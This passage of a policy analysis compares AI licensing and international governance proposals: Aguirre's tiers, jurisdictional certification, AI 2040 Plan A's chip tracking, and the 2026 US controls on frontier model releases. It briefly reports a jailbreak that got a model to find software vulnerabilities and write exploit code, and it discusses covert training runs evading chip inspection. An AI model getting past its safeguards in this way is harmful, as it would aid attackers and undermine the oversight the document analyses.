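AlphaFold is the easiest system to classify. A scientist enters a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted shape. The program takes no actions and does no other kind of work, so it is weak in autonomy and generality, but Aguirre lists it as strong in intelligence, and one strong property is enough to put it in RT-1. Its training used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so the caps and the register do not affect it. Accounting for a system's subject matter requires more judgement. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but he does not list the other subjects that would justify this or say how far up a system should move.

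A chatbot without tools is harder to classify. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre counts it as neither autonomous nor strong in intelligence, so it belongs in RT-1. He already counted o3 as strong in intelligence in 2025, and a chatbot built on a leading model of 2026 would surely qualify too. It would then have two strong properties, which puts it in RT-2. Without tools it can only write text for a person to act on, but the autonomy test includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. Often this takes only a short program that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. If a regulator considers that easy, the chatbot is in RT-3 even if no one has written the program. A developer can reasonably argue for RT-2 if it keeps the model on its own servers and blocks such use, but not if it releases the model's weights.

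A coding agent that works alone for a day is clearly strong in autonomy, since it plans, writes, tests and corrects its work through many steps without review. If the code meets a professional standard, the agent is also strong in intelligence, at least at its main task. It is probably general too, although its developer might argue that it is narrow because it only writes software. Generality is judged on tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model, and an agent built on a general language model can usually also draft a contract or plan an experiment. The agent therefore probably belongs in RT-3, and its developer would need approval before training and a guaranteed limit on risk before release. Companies were already selling this kind of product in 2026. A smaller agent trained almost entirely on code might stay in RT-2. Either agent would be barred if it exceeded one of the caps,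 regardless of its properties.

Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules, as strong in both generality and intelligence. Oddly, that puts it in RT-2, a tier above GPT-4.

### Properties that come in degrees

Assigning a system to a tier requires a yes-or-no judgment on each property, but Aguirre describes AI capability as a set of continuous spectra. His tests depend on words such as "significant", "easily" and "wide". An agent might work for ten minutes or ten hours before a person checks it, and the definitions don't specify where strong autonomy begins. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure any of the three properties, or on a definition of AGI. A company just below a boundary would save a great deal of money by staying below it, even if only officially.

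Intelligence also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computing on a task than they ever did in training. Such a model might look mediocre at a dollar per task and expert at a thousand dollars. A regulator would have to choose a budget for its tests, and a customer who spent more could then get a stronger system than the regulator assessed.

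The tier table also has no procedure for a model that turns out stronger than its developer expected, even though RT-2 and RT-3 impose duties before training. Aguirre warns against building systems first and judging them afterwards, because the money already spent creates pressure to use them. This warning favours placing projects whose tier is uncertain in the higher one, but it is not yet specific enough for regulators to apply consistently.

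Autonomy, generality and intelligence also tend to rise together. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, almost no frontier systems would fall in RT-2, and most leading chatbots would end up in RT-3. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such models would be less useful, but his liability rules are meant to encourage developers to accept that.

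Autonomy, generality and intelligence come in degrees, and *Keep the Future Human* deals with this mainly by separating what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. Prohibitions need sharp lines, so it defines them by compute. For everything else, it accepts grey areas and relies on capable regulators, with companies, non-profits and governments working out the definitions over time. Developers would carry the burden of proof, so one that could not show its system is narrow or passive would remain strictly liable. This works fairly well in a lawsuit, where doubt costs the developer money, but less well for licences, because regulators in different countries can still disagree about what the developer has shown.

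Aguirre accepts that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. To keep such a system off the market if it falls below 10²⁷ FLOP, a regulator would have to decide that it was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and refuse the licence.

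## National licences checked by an international certifier

Under Aguirre's plan, national authorities issue the licences, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model. An international certifier might narrow such differences by checking whether each country's licensing system met an agreed standard. Each country would still license its own developers. Countries whose systems failed the check would lose access to AI products, chips or both.

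Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) call this approach jurisdictional certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave firms and individual projects to national regulators. The idea comes from bodies that already audit governments on air safety, shipping and money laundering. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

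### Three versions of the design

To earn a certificate, a country might have to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and large data centres. In Trager and colleagues' example, a model needs a licence if its training takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer tells its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use, and the developer or an outside tester assesses the risks. The firm's own licence depends on its security and its record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips must account for every chip they buy, report large training runs and refuse to serve unlicensed firms or projects.

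These numbers are illustrative and somewhat inconsistent. A data centre just small enough to avoid a licence could host a training run that needed one, because a thousand H100 chips at half their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. The model threshold is a tenth of ControlAI's, low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust this threshold as training methods improved.

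*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes enforcing international standards by restricting chip exports. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects national rules for training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP to tighten in stages, from advance notice to a risk assessment and eventually to approval before training. An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.

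Advanced chips suit this purpose because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three suppliers and because, by Belfield's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips is advanced. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield's proposed agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules, and might eventually send its own inspectors.

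Sam Altman proposed a looser arrangement in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the forum as certifying countries, companies and safety standards.

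Altman's examples were air safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These work differently, since aviation auditors examine governments and IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) made a similar point about the AI companies' offer to governments, and called for government and civil society to help write the standards.

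| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body checks | Countries | Countries, companies and data centres | Countries and companies |
| Who licenses developers | National regulators | National regulators | Left open |
| What outsiders lose | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chip imports | Imports of advanced chips | Access to frontier models and markets |

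### How audits of countries work elsewhere

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that audits how well governments oversee flying. Its auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, and a country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, as the South African firm Deneys explains. ICAO does not license pilots or airlines and cannot ground them. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses each country against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. China accepts a foreign crew licence only if the country that issued it applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

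In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments but leaves penalties to ports, which may detain or turn away ships from countries with bad records. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, goes further by checking both whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations and, separately, whether the country's system achieves 11 practical results. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list.

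Aviation has the most detailed figures. ICAO (2025) had audited 187 countries by the end of 2024, with an average score of 67.7%. The weakest areas included fixing known safety problems (57%), continuing surveillance (63%) and qualified staff (63%). Governments apparently find it easier to pass laws than to employ people who can enforce them. The average reached 69% in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

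Countries can improve quickly after a disappointing audit. After a 2023 audit found its airports especially weak, Nigeria raised its score from 70% to 91% by April 2026 (African Pilot, 2026). But of the results that changed in 2022–2024, 25 rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so a certificate from several years ago may be a poor guide to the present.

ICAO completed only 36 full audits in those three years. At that pace, it would need more than 15 years to cover all 187 countries. Governments often ask for postponements, and in ICAO's separate programme on airport and airline security they did so for about 30% of audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the safety programme identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. In the same publication, a senior official saw a need to consider time limits on old audit results. An AI certifier could visit more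 often, at least at first, because only a few countries have frontier developers.

The members of an AI scheme would also have to set a pass mark for the certificate, choosing between a low one that most countries could meet and a high one that would exclude many. In ICAO's programme, 54 of the 187 countries would fail at a pass mark of 60%, and about 101 would fail at 75%, based on the 86 listed at or above that level in a summary poster (ICAO, 2025).

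The figures on money laundering are less encouraging. CoinGeek reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the FATF's recommendations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but the figure for effectiveness was only 21%. In 2025 nearly 70% of assessed jurisdictions still had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. If AI audits followed the same pattern, most members would have a sound licensing law, but far fewer would have a regulator able to refuse a licence.

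Trager and colleagues cite the rise to 76% as evidence that certification works, without mentioning the 21%. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain some of the improvement, and ICAO credits several efforts besides its audits.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a group of countries adopts the three-level scheme from the first section. One member is an invented country called Norland, where an invented company called Larch wants to train a large model and publish its parameters.

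The members first agree on a standard that sets the levels and the duties at each, and lets every country choose its own legal means of imposing them. Trager and colleagues thought that governments could agree on the structure of such an organisation within six months of a summit, and work out the standards separately. There is a precedent for moving that fast, since 52 governments negotiated the convention behind ICAO in about a month in 1944. But haste can leave gaps. The standard in this example requires developers to count "all computation used to train the model", but doesn't specify whether this includes the training of an older model from which the new one learns.

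Norland copies the standard into law and invites the certifier to audit its regulator. The auditors read the law, interview the regulator's engineers and go through old case files to see whether anyone checked the developers' figures. They find too few engineers, and grant a certificate on condition that Norland hires more. A smaller country could instead ask the certifier to monitor its firms, and handle only the legal penalties itself. This would probably be cheaper than building an agency, and other countries might trust the monitoring more. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company and said people would have less faith in a lift inspected by the building's owner.

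The certificate takes effect through the other members' trade laws, which allow imports of products that use Norland's AI and exports of advanced chips to Norland. The laws prohibit both kinds of trade with an uncertified neighbour. An import ban would be hard to enforce fully because customs officers cannot tell which model wrote the software in a car. Chip exports are easier to control because chips are physical goods. Trager and colleagues think World Trade Organization rules would probably permit both restrictions, provided they actually reduced the danger.

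They also suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with the neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. Countries usually need political will to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather another country did it, but under this condition they would need political will to stop the punishment. The arrangement could break down if one of the largest markets left, since other members might then drop their restrictions too.

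Larch now applies to its national regulator. The company and its data centre already have their licences, so the remaining question is the model, which will have 4 trillion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × 4 × 10¹² × 3.5 × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This puts the run in level 2, which covers 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. But much of the training text comes from an older Larch model that took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Counting that compute brings the total to 1.09 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is level 3. Larch would then have to submit a safety case and accept on-site inspectors, and it could not publish the parameters at all. Norland's regulator leaves out the older model's compute, as the European Commission would, and grants a level 2 licence. Another member, Castia, counts compute as Aguirre does and objects.

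The design by Trager and colleagues does not make clear who could settle this. The certifier judges countries, so it cannot move Larch to level 3. It could clarify the standard for later runs, or count the decision against Norland at the next audit, but Larch would probably have finished by then. ICAO has a quicker tool, a mandatory request for information between audits, but used it only four times in three years. Belfield's agency could examine the run directly. Altman's forum could presumably refuse to certify Larch without changing Norland's certificate.

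A standing panel that ruled on disputed tiers within a few weeks would fill the gap. It would also draw the certifier into individual cases, and a panel that heard enough of them would start to resemble an international licensing authority.

Suppose Norland's decision stands and Larch finishes the model. The proposed import rule requires only that the AI come from a certified country, so Castia's companies may use it. Castia could add its own tests, as the Americans do in aviation, but if every member did this the certificate would be worth little. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification schemes for electrical equipment, prevents this problem by forbidding countries to repeat each other's tests. Because Larch plans to publish the parameters, Castia's objection will have little effect unless it succeeds before release.

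A year later, chip records show that Larch secretly used a second data centre, and that the run alone took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Norland can withdraw Larch's licences, and data centres must then stop serving it. This ends work on Larch's next model but does not affect the published copies of its last one.

If Norland protects Larch, the certifier can withdraw Norland's certificate. Every AI company in the country then loses its foreign customers, including those that obeyed the rules. Members would hesitate to do this to a large economy over one firm's offence, so the certifier would probably need a milder sanction first, such as an equivalent of the FATF's grey list. Even the heaviest sanctions can fail. Iran was still subject to the FATF's call for action in February 2026 (FATF, 2026).

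Norland could also carry on for some time with the chips it already had. Belfield suggests a remote approval system, much like Aguirre's, for disabling smuggled chips, and it might help here too. Norland could regain its certificate and its supply of new chips by complying again.

### Compared with licences from an international body

An international body could instead license developers itself, as the European Central Bank licenses banks in the euro area. That body would have settled Larch's tier with a single decision. But governments would have to let foreign officials decide whether their most valuable companies may operate, and few have shown any willingness to do so. National licensing leaves the decision, and the power to enforce it, with the home government. Trager and colleagues point out that this approach might not need a treaty, since countries could write the trade rules into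 their own laws.

National regulators can also act faster against a developer, because they can enter a building or stop a run under domestic law. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the outcome depends heavily on politics. Changing the rules may well be slower, because every member has to adopt each new threshold. Epoch AI's projection suggests that a threshold can become outdated within two years, so a certifier would need members to let their regulators update thresholds without new legislation, as ControlAI's board could.

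The strongest argument for national licences is probably that they protect developers' secrets. Officials who examine an advanced model closely enough to judge its safety may learn how the developer built it. If they all work for the home government, fewer secrets reach competitors abroad. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between firms and the international body.

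The standards could still reveal some secrets. If an American laboratory discovered a training method that needed only a tenth of the usual computation, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to 10²⁵ for developers who have the method, but explaining the change would reveal that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest handling such information as the IAEA handles intelligence from its members, by letting few staff see it and penalising leaks. A country could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons. Trager and colleagues concede that governments would still keep some important discoveries to themselves. A rival government that received an unexplained request to lower its thresholds might also suspect that the request was meant to hold back its companies.

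The drawback of this arrangement is uneven enforcement. Developers would have a reason to settle in the country with the most lenient regulator that still passed its audits. Belfield warns of "compute havens", by analogy with tax havens, and expects chip-making countries to refuse to supply them. Refusing supply deals with countries that openly reject the standard, but it works less well against a member like Norland, which has a proper law and a certificate but decides doubtful cases in its own company's favour. A direct international licence would remove most of the national regulator's discretion, although the international body would still depend on local police and courts if a developer ignored it.

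Trager and colleagues allow for a compromise in which members could require the certifier, or a leading state, to monitor individual firms abroad before allowing trade in the most sensitive products. They expect this monitoring to be controversial and warn that it could make ordinary certification less attractive. Belfield's agency would start with light monitoring, such as comparing companies' published safety policies with what they did, and only later try inspecting the largest data centres.

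### Political direction of regulators in China

Critics of ControlAI's plan doubted that a Chinese regulator could be independent of politics. The objection matters more under jurisdictional certification, because other countries would rely on that regulator's decisions. China's Communist Party directs the regulators, ministries and courts, so an official who wanted to refuse a licence to a company the leadership favoured would have nowhere to appeal.

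Aviation shows that outsiders can audit a Chinese regulator. ICAO carried out full audits of both China and the United States in 2024, and both countries lend staff to the audit programme. At the end of that year, six countries, including Russia but not China, had unresolved "significant safety concerns". The comparison with AI is limited, because a government might gain a good deal from letting a favoured AI company skip a safety test, whereas no government gains from letting its airliners crash. Trager and colleagues similarly write that the permanent members of the Security Council have largely shared interests in air safety and atomic power, but somewhat divergent ones in AI regulation.

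Auditors could still learn a fair amount by checking whether the regulator had ever refused or delayed a state-backed developer, whether it verified compute figures itself, and whether officials who raised objections kept their jobs. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a regulator that has refused nobody may have had only good applicants, and an order given by telephone would not appear in the regulator's files.

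An audit would be least useful if the leadership wanted a dangerous run to go ahead in secret. The regulator might never hear of it, or the government could classify the project as military, which would put it outside Trager and colleagues' scheme. The United States could do the same. Belfield's approach would work somewhat better here, because some of its evidence would come from chip records and data centres. For example, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared run. Outside audits therefore only partly address the criticism, but they address more of it when auditors can check both the regulator and the machines.

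Other members would also find it awkward to meet a condition of strict political independence. ControlAI's British brief puts the regulator under a ministry. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to SiliconANGLE. Political direction can make a regulator stricter as well as more lenient. A certifier might do better to require published reasons for each licence and access to the supporting evidence. A regulator under political control could provide both if its government allowed it.

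China might not be a member in any case. After AI executives met G7 leaders in June 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted cooperation without China on chips and access to models. Belfield also thought an agency of American allies was more likely, because China was angry about existing chip controls and the West feared espionage.

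A smaller group of countries could agree sooner and share secrets more easily, but its developers would be competing with Chinese developers that followed different rules. Belfield's agreement would at least let China regain access to advanced chips by submitting to the agency's checks. The export controls of 2024 gave it no such option. Altman's forum depended on American leadership, which President Trump's rejection of international schemes put in doubt.

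## AI 2040: Plan A: a joint American and Chinese regime with a rising ceiling

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, depends on a deal between China and the United States, whereas Altman's forum might leave China out. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

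Plan A is also a scenario, told year by year. The two governments agree in 2029 to stop racing, have the means of inspection ready in 2030, and hold off superintelligence until 2040. Plan A recommends this deal but does not predict it. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

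The plan has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, as under jurisdictional certification, but no outside body certifies the regulators. Instead, the United States and China inspect each other.

### Licensed customers and whitesites

The licensing starts with chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who also wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments would tell the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia, China's Huawei and Taiwan's TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. Both governments would send auditors to check compliance.

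Chips already in use would move to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". A data centre would qualify by letting in the other country's auditors and running monitoring equipment that both sides trust. New chips could go only to whitesites, so a developer without space in one could not legally train a large model. The auditors in the factories would also track chips from the point of manufacture, which ControlAI's plan did not do.

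Some of the inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none are removed. But counting chips does not show what they are computing. According to Astral Codex Ten, equipment that could show this would take another year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

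### The chips that inspectors might miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is mainly because most chips sit in enormous, hard-to-hide data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

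The records are weakest for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten count roughly 20 million frontier chips, and 1.5% of that is 300,000. The units differ, since a new chip can do the work of several H100s, but smuggling alone could plausibly account for the whole 1.5%.

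That doesn't refute the estimate, because many smuggled chips may be in large Chinese data centres that American inspectors would find anyway. Old chips also matter less each year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth of total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for four years, a fixed hidden stock's share of the total would fall to less than a hundredth of its original level. Smuggling that continues up to the deal is the more serious risk. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions that followed the plan, says its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

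Even 1.5% is a lot of computing power. At half their peak speed, 300,000 H100s would take about 78 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the point at which both ControlAI and Aguirre would ban training. To finish that quickly, the owner would have to gather the chips at one site using roughly 300 megawatts, about 30 times the power of the smallest site satellites can reliably detect.

AI 2040: Plan A calculates that a covert project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled that a secret project would need ten years to do one year's work. In the version of the story without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only about a year after the pause would have begun.

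A shortage of chips would probably do much to slow a covert project. If a leading company had a tenth of the world's chips, a project with 1.5% would need almost seven years to do the computing that company could do in one. But the covert project could avoid some of that work by reading everything the licensed companies published.

### How the ceiling moves

Under Plan A, a company in a whitesite may train models only up to a capability ceiling, which the two governments intend from the start to raise. ControlAI and Aguirre define their ceilings in FLOP instead. Plan A's tiers are in effect successive stages, since every developer stays at the same level until both governments agree to open the next.

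Governments decide whether to raise the ceiling mainly on the basis of published research. Companies must disclose the work done in their frontier training centres, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, calls this disclosure the main way the regime's rules are decided. Outside researchers can then challenge a company's safety claims before the ceiling rises. Governments also need evidence that the licensed data centres could keep models at the next level secure. The plan aims for most progress to come from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, which should make each step easier to foresee.

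The two countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate so that neither gains a lead by staying in the agreement. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. China would have a strong reason to leave the agreement long before then.

Keeping the ceiling fixed would also be risky. Arms-control agreements tend to break down. The United States and Russia's New START treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. While the ceiling stayed fixed, any covert project would keep working, and better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous training within reach of smaller sites. "AI 2040: Plan A" therefore aims to get what is needed from the deal within a decade or two.

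In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. AI 2040 argues that people could keep such systems under control even if the systems' goals were somewhat wrong, but that this would not work for superintelligence. During the pause, the systems would help researchers learn how to make more powerful AI safe. The scenario ends the pause in 2040, though 80,000 Hours reports that it could continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved. That would be the safest course on technical grounds, but the agreement would have to hold for longest, and by the authors' own reasoning such agreements do not last.

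A capability ceiling will lead to disputes that a limit in FLOP would avoid. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, in which AI keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The research is public, so other companies and non-profits notice, and a frantic argument follows about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such an argument short of ending the agreement. If the agreement ends, the plan calls for the destruction of data centres built since it began. The two governments would also be judging their own dispute. In one passage, the American president and Xi Jinping work out capability limits by telephone. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this overrated personal diplomacy.

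### What companies and other countries get

Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek could still train and sell models, provided they did so in whitesites and below the ceiling. They would lose their research secrets, but their conversations with customers would stay private. "AI 2040: Plan A" expects dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders as a result, and regards that as a benefit.

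Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a related rule limiting how a company divides its computing power. In their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), each company logs the chip time and purpose of every job it runs. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66% of computing power without the rule. With the rule, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would not work against companies determined to cheat, for instance by labelling research as something else, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

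A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that private companies would keep their licences. The commenter argued that a government would probably take the companies over if it believed superintelligence was near, and would have no reason to make a deal with China if it didn't. American law already gives the government some of the powers it would need for a takeover, such as those in the Defense Production Act.

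Other countries would join later as observers with little or no vote. In return for following the rules, they would receive data centres in their countries, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth from them. Astral Codex Ten describes this as more a nice gesture than a necessity, since no other country could do much with AI alone. Observers would therefore have a weak claim if the two powers stopped sharing. According to 80,000 Hours, placing data centres abroad would also let each power destroy its rival's without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. American data centres might be in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

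### An agreement with a closed top tier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter American and Chinese agreement in November 2025. It has much the same partners as Plan A and also relies on tracking chips, but it limits training compute, monitoring a middle band of training runs and banning anything larger. Current, beneficial uses of AI could continue. The ban would stay until AI development can proceed safely, whereas a developer at Plan A's ceiling can expect it to rise within a year or so. MIRI's agreement also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while Plan A requires companies to publish their research. MIRI's version requires fewer judgements about individual models, but gives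 governments and companies less in return for complying.

### Would either country sign?

*AI 2040: Plan A* argues that China would have good reasons to accept the deal. Its leaders also worry about disruption and loss of control, and since China is behind, enforced parity would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that this would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way of holding China back. Better inspection addresses cheating, but it doesn't resolve this disagreement about who ends up ahead.

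The scenario avoids the American half of the problem by assuming a wise president. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower American research to slow Chinese developers too, because they build largely on American progress. That would make going first less risky, but if he is wrong, the United States would give up part of its lead before China had agreed to anything.

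The scheme would also need agencies to run it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that such talks need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. Without them, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". A ceiling that moves every year or so would need those agencies even more than a fixed one would.

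### Surveillance and published research

Critics also fear that controlling chips would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten answers by separating a regulation's direct effect from the powers that governments acquire in enforcing it. The direct effect would probably be to raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would cancel roughly a month of that decline.

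Enforcement is the harder part. Inspecting giant data centres hardly affects ordinary people, but searching for missing chips could reach much smaller firms and universities. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a dangerous model could be trained on university-scale hardware, stopping it completely might take measures that look authoritarian. The plan aims to end the pause before then, so the objection becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts.

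Some critics think the plan is too permissive. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, points out that the plan assumes dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and to publish it under the plan's rules. A limit on data centres would then achieve little. The reader would restrict advanced research to people with a security clearance and criminalise sharing the results, which amounts to licensing researchers as well as data centres.

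*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs using far less computing power than the frontier have been rare, and that nothing in the plan should make them more common. On the forum, defenders added that the plan does aim to slow algorithmic progress. They also pointed out a weakness in secrecy, because if only Washington and Beijing had the efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. One of the plan's authors thought that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

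## The United States in 2026: approval of model releases without a licensing law

All four blueprints begin with new laws or a new agreement between countries. In June 2026 the United States government started controlling the release of frontier models without either. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. A White House official later denied that companies needed the government's permission.

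### From a voluntary order to an export ban

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House then drafted an order on AI security. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he disliked the text and, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed the order on 2 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying had by then cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

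The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

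On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

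Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said nobody had told it why it should pause, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

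Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to release it first to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

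The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had been under controls for 18 days, returned the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day limited preview and more tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore could not see how the government proposed to handle the next model.

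### Had the companies needed permission?

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", then added a White House official's objection that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases, that any testing was voluntary, and that the June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

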